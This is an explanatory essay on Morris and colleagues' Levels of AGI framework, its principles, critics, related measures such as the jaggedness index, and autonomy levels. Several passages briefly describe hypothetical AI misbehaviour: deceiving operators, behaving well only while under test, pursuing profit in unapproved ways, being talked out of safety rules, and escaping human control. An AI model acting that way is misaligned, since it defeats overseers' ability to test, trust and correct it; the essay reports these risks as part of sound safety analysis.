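# Meredith Ringel Morris and the Levels of AGI Framework

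## Morris's career and the six principles for defining AGI

Levels of AGI is a framework for describing an AI system's progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) grade systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it can do to a given standard). They treat autonomy, the share of the work that people hand over to the system, as a separate matter for designers and users to decide. All eight authors were affiliated with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

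The first author, Meredith Ringel Morris, comes from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers to suit them. Machine learning researchers do not usually consider HCI central to their field, and Morris has argued that they should. Days before the paper first appeared, she was scheduled to give a talk titled *AGI is Coming... Is HCI Ready?* (2023) at UIST, a research conference on user interfaces. In the abstract for a version at the University of British Columbia, she described her "journey from AGI skeptic" to believing that AGI was less than a decade away. She also asked how people will check an answer that a system has reached by methods unlike human reasoning. The framework reflects the same concerns. It compares AI systems with skilled people doing tasks that people value, and *Levels of AGI* holds that a more capable model makes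 new ways of working with it possible but does not determine which one to use.

Morris earned her bachelor's degree in computer science at Brown University and her doctorate at Stanford under Terry Winograd. (Winograd's 1971 program SHRDLU, which followed typed English commands about toy blocks, is one of the framework's examples of "Emerging Narrow AI".) Her dissertation was about gestures and on-screen controls for several people sharing one touch-sensitive surface. At Microsoft Research she built SearchTogether, an early system for searching the web as a group, and founded the Ability group, which works on technology for people with disabilities.

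At Google, Morris first directed People + AI Research, a team in the Responsible AI organization, and then joined Google Brain, which was one of the company's AI research groups. Her Stanford University biography page still lists her at Google Brain, but Google Research's profile, *Meredith Ringel Morris*, gives her current title as Director and Principal Scientist for Human-AI Interaction at Google DeepMind. She is also an affiliate professor at the University of Washington.

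Morris and her co-authors, including the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, posted the paper *Levels of AGI* on 4 November 2023. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it in July 2024 as a position paper, a category for papers that argue for a view. In the revision of 24 September 2025, the authors renamed Level 4 of the scale from "Virtuoso AGI" to "Exceptional AGI", which they think describes the level better. Older accounts of the framework, including most press coverage, use the old name.

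### Nine definitions and what the authors kept

Morris and colleagues developed their principles by reviewing nine earlier definitions of AGI or similar concepts and noting what each would make easy or impossible to measure.

The oldest definition is the Turing Test of 1950, in which a person exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is human or machine. Simple programs have fooled people for decades, and by 2023 language models could pass some versions of the test, so passing is not enough to show general intelligence. *Levels of AGI* does follow Turing in setting aside whether machines can think, and argues that what a machine can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean the claim, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Scientists have no agreed method for telling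 whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could apply a definition that required consciousness. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, wrote of systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has succeeded without learning as people do.

These cases lead to the principle of judging capabilities, not processes. An AGI need not be conscious or think like a human. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Morris said there are "important scientific questions" about how models produce their results, but she and her co-authors wanted to "acknowledge the practicality of what's happening."

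Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in October 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of that year could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages, handle images as well as text and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that these models are general but do not consider them AGI. In their view, a model that can write code or do mathematics, but cannot do so reliably, does not perform well enough. Their second principle is therefore that a definition of AGI needs both generality and performance.

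Morris and colleagues think physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not a precondition for AGI. They agree on this with Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI in the early 2000s for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Some proposed tests do require physical skill. In the coffee test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines AGI as flexible, general intelligence with human resourcefulness and reliability, proposed five tests, including a variant of this one, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. The others are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues like the idea of attaching tests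 to a definition, but they doubt that passing these five would be enough.

Their reasoning here is weaker than elsewhere. They observe that robotics lags behind other abilities, which is a good reason to measure physical and other abilities separately but hardly shows that handling objects takes no intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with them. Morris and her co-authors do acknowledge that some cognitive tasks may need a body.

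In a 2015 book, Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, and Marcus's word "flexible" also suggests an ability to learn. "Levels of AGI" therefore adds metacognitive tasks to cognitive ones in its third principle. Metacognitive tasks involve one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and her colleagues approve of the definition's disregard for inner mechanisms, and economic value can at least be measured. But artistic creativity and emotional intelligence have no clear price. A system also has to be on the market to earn anything, and legal, ethical or social reasons may keep a capable one off it. If AGI required actually replacing labor, a regulator could postpone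 it by refusing a license. The fourth principle therefore defines AGI by potential rather than deployment, so demonstrating that a system can replace labor is enough. According to press reports cited in a 2025 paper by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, who criticize AGI as a research goal, OpenAI and Microsoft nonetheless agreed to tie AGI to profits, counting it as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion.

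Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, also proposed a financial test: whether an AI given $100,000 and several months can make $1 million. He called the ability needed to pass it "artificial capable intelligence". Morris and colleagues find the target narrower than OpenAI's and possibly dangerous, since a system that pursues only profit may do so in ways its owners would never approve. But they value the test's use of a long, multi-step task in the real world. Their fifth principle is therefore ecological validity, which is how closely a test matches real tasks that people do and value for economic, social or artistic reasons. Following this principle may mean giving up measures that are popular mainly because a computer can score them.

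All nine definitions describe, or can be read as describing, a single endpoint. The sixth principle calls instead for a series of levels, modeled on the driving automation standard from SAE International, an engineering association. That standard runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full self-driving, and gives carmakers and regulators a shared vocabulary for the stages between. A similar scale for AGI can place several rival definitions at different levels. "Levels of AGI" puts Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at "Emerging AGI", the lowest AI level; Legg's, Shanahan's and Suleyman's at about "Competent AGI", one level up; and OpenAI's at "Exceptional AGI". Part of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is therefore about which level should count as AGI.

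The framework, like the levels of driving automation, grades by stages, but the analogy is otherwise loose. The driving levels sort cars by whether the person or the machine does the driving, which is closer to what the framework calls autonomy than to what it calls performance. Driving is also a single task, with fairly clear standards for doing it well.

### Where the principles strain

Leaving processes out of the definition can hide a safety risk that the paper itself describes. Morris and colleagues expect that a system able to outperform its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. A system that behaves well only while it is under test would earn the same score as one that has the goals its operators intended. To tell the two apart, a tester needs evidence about their inner workings, or a test that the first system does not recognize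 as one. Morris and colleagues acknowledge some of this in a footnote, where they write that progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, "may enable process-oriented metrics" that future definitions could use.

Mitchell's doubts apply even to a harmless system. She told Scientific American that tests such as the bar exam fail to separate a model that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly, so a high score does not show the same ability in a model as it would in a person. The framework partly addresses this with a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks, because a model cannot have memorized a task that did not exist when it was trained. This approach handles memorization far better than deception. Judging a system by its capabilities seems right for deciding whether it is an AGI, but a high level does not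 show that the system is safe, and Morris and her colleagues hold that higher levels bring graver risks.

"Potential, not deployment" is also in tension with the demand for realistic tests, because a system's potential can merit a higher level than what ordinary people can do with it. The paper's example is DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of 2022. Morris and colleagues estimate that it is at the "Expert" level, because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. They add that in practice it may be only "Competent", one level lower, because most people cannot write the instructions that get the best out of it. As evidence, they cite user studies and an online marketplace where skilled prompt writers sell their prompts. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance".

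Much of the conflict goes away if "deployment" just means release to the public. A laboratory can measure what ordinary users achieve with the ordinary interface without selling anything. It can also test dangerous abilities in a sealed environment, and Morris and her co-authors recommend applying the principle this way. Evaluators must still choose which users to test. The typical user matters most for estimating a system's benefits, while misuse is better estimated from skilled and determined users, whose results come closer to the system's full potential. The paper has no rule for choosing between them, and a single grade would hide the difference in their results.

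### The objection to AGI as a goal

For Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, better definitions are not enough. Their paper, which ICML published a year after the framework, describes six traps in choosing research goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use one word and wrongly suppose that they share a goal.
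- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to experiments that cannot refute anything.
- Presuming value-neutrality: a technical-sounding definition hides political and ethical choices.
- Goal lottery: incentives or luck select a goal that has little merit, such as topping a popular benchmark.
- Generality debt: developers appeal to a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: affected communities and other disciplines have no part in setting the goals.

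They want many specific goals in place of a single grand one, with more people involved in choosing them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the Levels of AGI paper as an example of the view they oppose, but they credit it with arguably easing the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They say standards built around named risks would also reveal some of the hidden values. They admit that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps, but argue that people mostly adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which works against having many specific goals. They also think the term now attracts too much hype for careful definitions to contain. If the field must have a common goal, they say, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

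Morris and colleagues had given their reasons for keeping the concept before this criticism appeared. They note that human-level intelligence has been a goal of many researchers since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and that leading companies include such goals in their mission statements. The concept also involves a prediction that AI will become more general until it matches and then exceeds the breadth of human abilities, with consequences for jobs and the balance of power between states. Some researchers also use it to mark the point at which extreme risks begin.

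None of this shows that AGI is a *good* goal, and Morris and her co-authors do not really try to show that it is. They argue that people are already pursuing, forecasting and fearing AGI, so they need to be able to say what they mean by it. One can agree with Blili-Hamelin and colleagues about what researchers should aim for and still want a scale that shows how far the laboratories have got. The critics' worry about benchmarks is harder to set aside, because a scale with "Superhuman" at the top encourages people to try to reach that level.

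Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, raised a more radical objection, telling Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different abilities can work against each other, as in young children, who learn quickly but plan poorly. The framework is compatible with much of this because it measures generality by the number of tasks a system does well, which doesn't require a single underlying faculty.

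Morris is closer to her critics on the purpose of the technology than the two titles suggest. In "HCI for AGI", an article she wrote alone, Morris (2025) says her field's job is to make AI "useful to and usable by people to accomplish tasks they value", and Morris (2026) repeated the point in a lecture at the University of Washington. The strongest criticism is generality debt. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to define specific, measurable properties before they call generality desirable, and the framework does not specify which tasks make a system general or how many of them it must pass.

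## How the framework grades performance and generality, and how to measure them

The framework sorts AI systems into a table with six rows for levels of performance and two columns for generality. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general ones handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Morris and colleagues chose the table's example systems in 2023 and call their placement approximate because an exact rating would need a standard set of tests.

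| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson; leading language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding | Not yet achieved |
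| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) | Artificial superintelligence (ASI): not yet achieved |

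From Level 2 up, the framework compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction matters most for uncommon skills. A chess program that beats half of all adults is not Competent, because many adults barely know the rules.

A general system's level is the lowest performance it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those that require factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging AGI. That rating is about one level short of AGI by Legg's definition and three levels short by OpenAI's.

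Percentiles stop being informative at the top of the scale. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. Since no person can do these things, even a system that does them badly outperforms everyone.

The Expert rating for DALL-E 2 shows that the scale is hard to apply even to one task. Morris and colleagues did not rate the system Exceptional because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. But they justified the Expert rating by comparing it with most people, who cannot draw well. Under their own rule, the comparison should be with people who can, and beating the general public is weak evidence of reaching the 90th percentile of that group. They are more convincing when they argue that the difficulty of writing prompts may lower the system to Competent in ordinary use. A better interface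 could then raise its level in use without any change to the model.

### How many tasks are "most"?

The framework does not specify what share of tasks a system must handle, and its wording varies. Morris and colleagues refer to "most" tasks and to passing "the majority" of a benchmark, but they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage". They doubt that it will be 100%, since people have general intelligence without being good at everything.

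An example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose a system is tested on a benchmark of ten tasks. It reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks and the 50th percentile on two, and does no better than an unskilled person on the other two.

| Share of tasks that counts as "most" | What the imaginary system achieves on that share | Its level |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 90th percentile on 6 of 10 | Expert AGI |
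| At least 80% | 50th percentile or better on 8 of 10 | Competent AGI |
| At least 90% | Unskilled level or better on 10 of 10 | Emerging AGI |

The choice of tasks also affects the rating. If the testers split one weak task into three, the system reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks out of twelve. That is no longer more than half, so its rating drops to Competent even under the most lenient rule. Morris and colleagues also ask whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. If they were, failing to learn new skills could by itself keep the imaginary system at Emerging.

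### The living benchmark

Morris and colleagues did not build a benchmark to settle these questions. They thought the work was too complex for one paper and wanted other organizations and disciplines to take part. They described what a benchmark should cover, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and metacognition. The metacognitive part would include knowing when to ask for help, which requires a system to predict how well it will do. Some tasks would be open-ended or interactive and need human judges.

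No list can cover everything a general system might do, so the authors want a living benchmark with an agreed procedure for adding tasks. A system that passes most of the tasks at some level, including the new ones, has reached that level for practical purposes. It might still fail tests that nobody has thought of, but those failures should be too unusual to matter. To show that a system falls short, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But it is unclear how many such tasks are enough until someone sets the share of tasks a system must pass.

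Ratings from a living benchmark would also be hard to compare over time. A model that earns the Competent level one year may fail the tasks added the next, so testers would have to keep old models running to retest them. Morris and colleagues suggest deciding task by task whether the people in the comparison may use tools. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, it makes more sense to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none.

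### Ten faculties and a different baseline

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind group that included Morris and Legg returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on psychology and neuroscience to divide intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

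Testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions. For each of the ten faculties, they would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms, and together these percentages would form its "cognitive profile". Testers should keep the tasks private so that no model can train on them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to report how uncertain each percentage is, partly because the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

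The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high school diploma, whereas the 2023 framework compares systems with skilled adults. The two groups are similar at reading a newspaper but differ widely at writing code and knowing the law, both of which are in the taxonomy. In those areas, a system could beat 90% of the sample and still do worse than an average programmer or lawyer. The 50th percentile in a cognitive profile is therefore not equivalent to the Competent level.

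Burnell and colleagues (2026) are stricter about weaknesses than the 2023 rule, which tolerates some failures as long as a system does well at most tasks. They expect that a serious weakness in even one faculty will leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do. They do not say which profile would amount to AGI. In their view, even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further checks, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

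The tests Burnell and colleagues propose would also be further from real work. A test has to isolate one ability to diagnose a weakness, but the 2023 framework's principle of ecological validity favors realistic tasks, which usually mix several. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical performance, and they consider tests of actual workflows essential before deployment. Many of the tests do not exist yet, and they found large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks in other areas are public, so the answers may be in models' training data.

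### A percentage score for AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, a group outside Google DeepMind that includes Gary Marcus, had already proposed a definition with a fixed passing score in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and how good it is at them. Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

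| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

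GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A total score lets strength in one area offset weakness in the other. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also say that other weights would be reasonable, so their definition settles the question Morris and her co-authors left open partly by convention.

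The two proposals also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues say that using web search to make up for unreliable recall, or a very long prompt to substitute for lasting memory, is a "capability contortion" that hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since people use it that way and outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They concede that looking up a historical event does not show that a system remembers it. Testing the whole system seems better for predicting what it can do for its users, while testing abilities separately seems better for finding out why it fails.

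### The jaggedness index

A single level can hide a system's weaknesses, just as a total can. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (January 2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues proposed a way to measure jaggedness, which is how far a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human one. Because people's abilities are also uneven, the system is compared with the average of a group of people.

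For each task the authors calculate a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model is above or below the human average. If x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the standard deviation of the human scores, then z = (x − μ)/σ. They clip extreme values at a limit C. If C is 3, any z-score above 3 counts as 3 and any below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

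J = √[(1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

Here N is the number of tasks, z′ᵢ is the clipped score on task i and z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores. If a model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task, J is 0 and the model is perfectly smooth.

The worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong US high school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

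| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Average z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8%) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 41%, z = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average is 0.49, and each of its scores is about 1.50 away from that, so J = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's average is 1.38, and each of its scores is 0.91 away from that, so J = 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, and it is smoother because its improvement was larger on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

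Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and it can't show much more because, with two tasks, J is just half the difference between the z-scores. They also use different human baselines, treating the AIME contestants as experts but comparing the puzzle scores with a general human average. If the AIME scores were compared with those of ordinary adults, both models would probably look stronger at mathematics and more jagged.

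The tests also cap the z-score a model can reach. A perfect AIME score of 15 gives a z-score of 2.50, while a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives only 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would still have a J of 0.47.

Clipping can have the opposite effect. With a limit of 3, a model that is 3 standard deviations above people on one task and 12 above them on another counts as perfectly smooth. As a model overtakes people on more tasks, its J could fall toward zero while the differences between its abilities grow. The measure needs some such device, because a single extreme score could outweigh the rest and a task that no person can do might give an infinite score. The authors acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and mention an alternative method based on medians.

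The result also depends on which abilities go into the profile. Morris and colleagues describe three options. Cognitive abilities fall into a manageable ten to twenty categories, but users may not know what a weakness in one of them means in practice. Practical skills such as coding are easier to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 of them. Records of how people use AI show its economic effects, but only after they have occurred.

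### Jaggedness, safety and governance

In 2023, Morris and her co-authors warned that a system might become strong in chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning. The jaggedness paper similarly notes that a model that is very persuasive but often wrong poses a different risk from one that is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safety rules. Standard profiles would let outsiders compare models' strengths and weaknesses without having to piece them together from companies' inconsistent documentation.

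Morris and colleagues do not assume that a smooth model is safe. A jagged system may need people to do what it cannot, which makes it less likely to escape human control. Planning a biological attack takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so a rise in a model's general ability, which they call its "floor", may be an early warning of this risk. Under their safety frameworks, AI companies mostly look for spikes in particular dangerous abilities. Morris and colleagues argue for tracking the floor too.

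Governments could use the same information to prepare. If models' skill at finding software flaws is rising fastest, officials may have time to protect power grids and banks. The authors also expect jagged systems to complement workers, who can still do what the systems do badly. Smoother systems might have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people, but might then replace workers quickly.

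These are hypotheses, and the authors call for research to test them. They make J a poor safety measure by itself, because high and low values can both indicate risk. The profile is more useful because it shows which abilities are strong.

Morris and colleagues now describe a level of AGI as a floor of capability with spikes above it, which changes the framework slightly. In places they mean a floor across *all* skills, which is stricter than the "most tasks" rule of 2023. They also suggest that a system with a Competent floor and the right spikes could have effects they previously expected only at higher levels.

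### Where the models of late 2026 fall

The published ratings are out of date. The September 2025 revision of the framework still lists only chatbots from 2023 under Emerging AGI and marks every higher general level "not yet achieved". The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Legg's public statements are the closest thing to a newer rating from a co-author of the framework. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his simpler scale. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, full AGI can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and superintelligence goes beyond that. After OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, citing OpenAI's new model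 GPT-6 Astra, Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was too early to say so. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) that he still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

His doubt about OpenAI's definition is compatible with a fairly high rating, since a system can fall short of Exceptional AGI and still be Competent or even Expert. The forecast is better evidence of his view, because Minimal AGI closely resembles Legg's older definition, which the framework puts at about Competent AGI. He presumably does not think Astra has reached that level. His colleagues also speak of AGI as still to come. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Legg co-wrote, says it might arrive within a decade or less. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind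 with Legg and Suleyman, expects it in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that "competent AGI" is here, but it uses its own four-stage scale. The first stage requires effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which a system could do while still being classed as narrow in Morris's table.

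Still, the reasons Morris and colleagues gave in 2023 for the Emerging rating have weakened. Mathematics was one of their two examples of a weak area, but Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They also mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Few skilled adults, if any, could match these results. Forrester adds that ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series of puzzles that are easier for people than for machines, went from unsolvable to solved in six months.

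One can infer from this evidence that the best models of late 2026 are at least Competent at more than half of cognitive tasks and well above Competent in much of mathematics and programming, though nobody has measured this with the framework's benchmark. If "most" means a simple majority, these models are probably Competent AGI. If it means nine tasks in ten, including learning lasting new skills and knowing when to ask for help, whether they qualify is an open question, because Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests in several areas, including learning and metacognition.

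## Autonomy levels and the risks of deployment

After a system has been rated, people still have to decide how much work to hand over to it. Morris and colleagues describe that choice with six autonomy levels, from a person doing everything to an AI system working alone. For each level, they estimate how capable a system must be for people to use it that way successfully, and they describe the new risks that would follow.

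| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that unlocks it | Risks it brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | None | Only existing risks |
| 1: AI as a Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar, translating a sign with an app | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
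| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarizing documents, generating code | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals and tasks | Training with a chess program, socializing with AI characters | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the system as a person, rapid social change |
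| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Scientific discovery, such as work on protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants (listed as "not yet unlocked") | Likely: Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment (the system pursues goals nobody intended), concentration of power |

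In the framework, "Expert" refers both to a role, "AI as an Expert", in which the system leads the work, and to a level of performance, Expert AGI. A narrow system generally needs a higher performance level than a general one to unlock the same role, because a general system may exceed its overall level on the task it is given.

### What capability unlocks

Morris and colleagues' central claim is that a more capable model makes new autonomy levels possible, but people do not have to choose them. They give the example of fully self-driving cars. Even when these are widely available, people will still have reasons to drive themselves, whether to learn, to take a driving test, for pleasure, or because extreme weather has made the sensors unreliable. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant, or give it more freedom in some settings than in others.

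At the higher autonomy levels of Collaborator, Expert and Agent, a system may need more than skill at the task to work well. It may also need to determine when to ask for help and to model what its user thinks and wants. For example, a model that writes excellent code but never detects ambiguous instructions would be better suited to the Consultant role than the Agent role.

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Morris and colleagues say that such scales focus on how much control designers give the computer, whereas theirs describes how person and system work together. They also cite Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who argues that a highly automated system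 can still leave people highly in control. They consider his view compatible with theirs, but their table does little to reflect it, because its levels form a single scale on which the system's role grows as the person's shrinks.

OpenAI's five levels, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, put capability and autonomy on one scale. The levels are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people, agents that can take actions, "innovators" that help to invent things, and "organizations" that can do the work of a whole organization. Ranking agents above reasoners makes greater autonomy look like progress in itself. A system such as AlphaFold, which helps scientists make discoveries but takes no actions of its own, is hard to place on this scale. When MIT Technology Review interviewed Legg and Morris about their framework in November 2023, Legg complained that people used the term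 AGI to mean different things. The level numbers are now ambiguous too, since "Level 3" can mean Expert AGI, AI as a Collaborator or OpenAI's agents.

### One request at five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, show how much an agent's autonomy can vary while the model stays the same. They imagine a user asking an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer to help them understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release. The model, its tools and the request are the same at all five levels, which they name after the *user's* role.

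| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1: Operator | Suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request, completes lines of code | Plans the work and starts or approves every action |
| L2: Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarizes reports | Edits the plan, analyzes the data and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3: Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which topics to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but cannot take over |
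| L4: Approver | Chooses the data and methods, and asks for passwords or permission when it needs them | Approves or rejects important actions |
| L5: Observer | Does everything, including the charts and the final report | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off |

In Morris's scheme, the consultant is the AI. It resembles the agent at L1 because it acts only when the user asks. The main danger in that role is over-trust. The model may summarize a report wrongly and the user may believe the summary, but the user chose the report and can check the summary against it.

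At L5 the same model might choose an unsuitable dataset early on, base its whole analysis on it and present the result in a polished report. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound in this way. Greater autonomy also gives attackers more ways in, especially if the agent stores passwords. If the model has goals of its own, it can take many steps toward them before anybody looks at the log. Users may still trust the model too much, and they now have to judge an entire report instead of one summary. The risk of someone misusing the model's knowledge changes less, because an AI consultant can also explain dangerous chemistry to someone willing to do the practical work.

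Feng and colleagues agree with Morris that autonomy is a design decision, but separate it more sharply from capability. In their view, strong models are useful at every level of autonomy, whereas earlier frameworks, including hers, suggest that strong models matter mainly at the higher levels. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

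Their proposed test partly undoes this separation. Testers first run the agent alone, and if its success rate passes a set threshold, they rate it L5. Otherwise they repeat the tasks with more and more help until it passes. Two agents with the same design could then receive different autonomy ratings just because one has a weaker model and needs more help.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, presents the two schemes side by side, one based on the agent's role and the other on the user's. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites both but adopts the one by Feng and colleagues, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. It also describes autonomy in Morris's framework as "a central axis of both capability and risk", which blurs the distinction she and her co-authors wanted to make. The user-based levels are probably more practical for a company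 assessing its own agents, because each comes with controls a reviewer can look for, such as a way to take over or an off switch.

### Risks that come with capability

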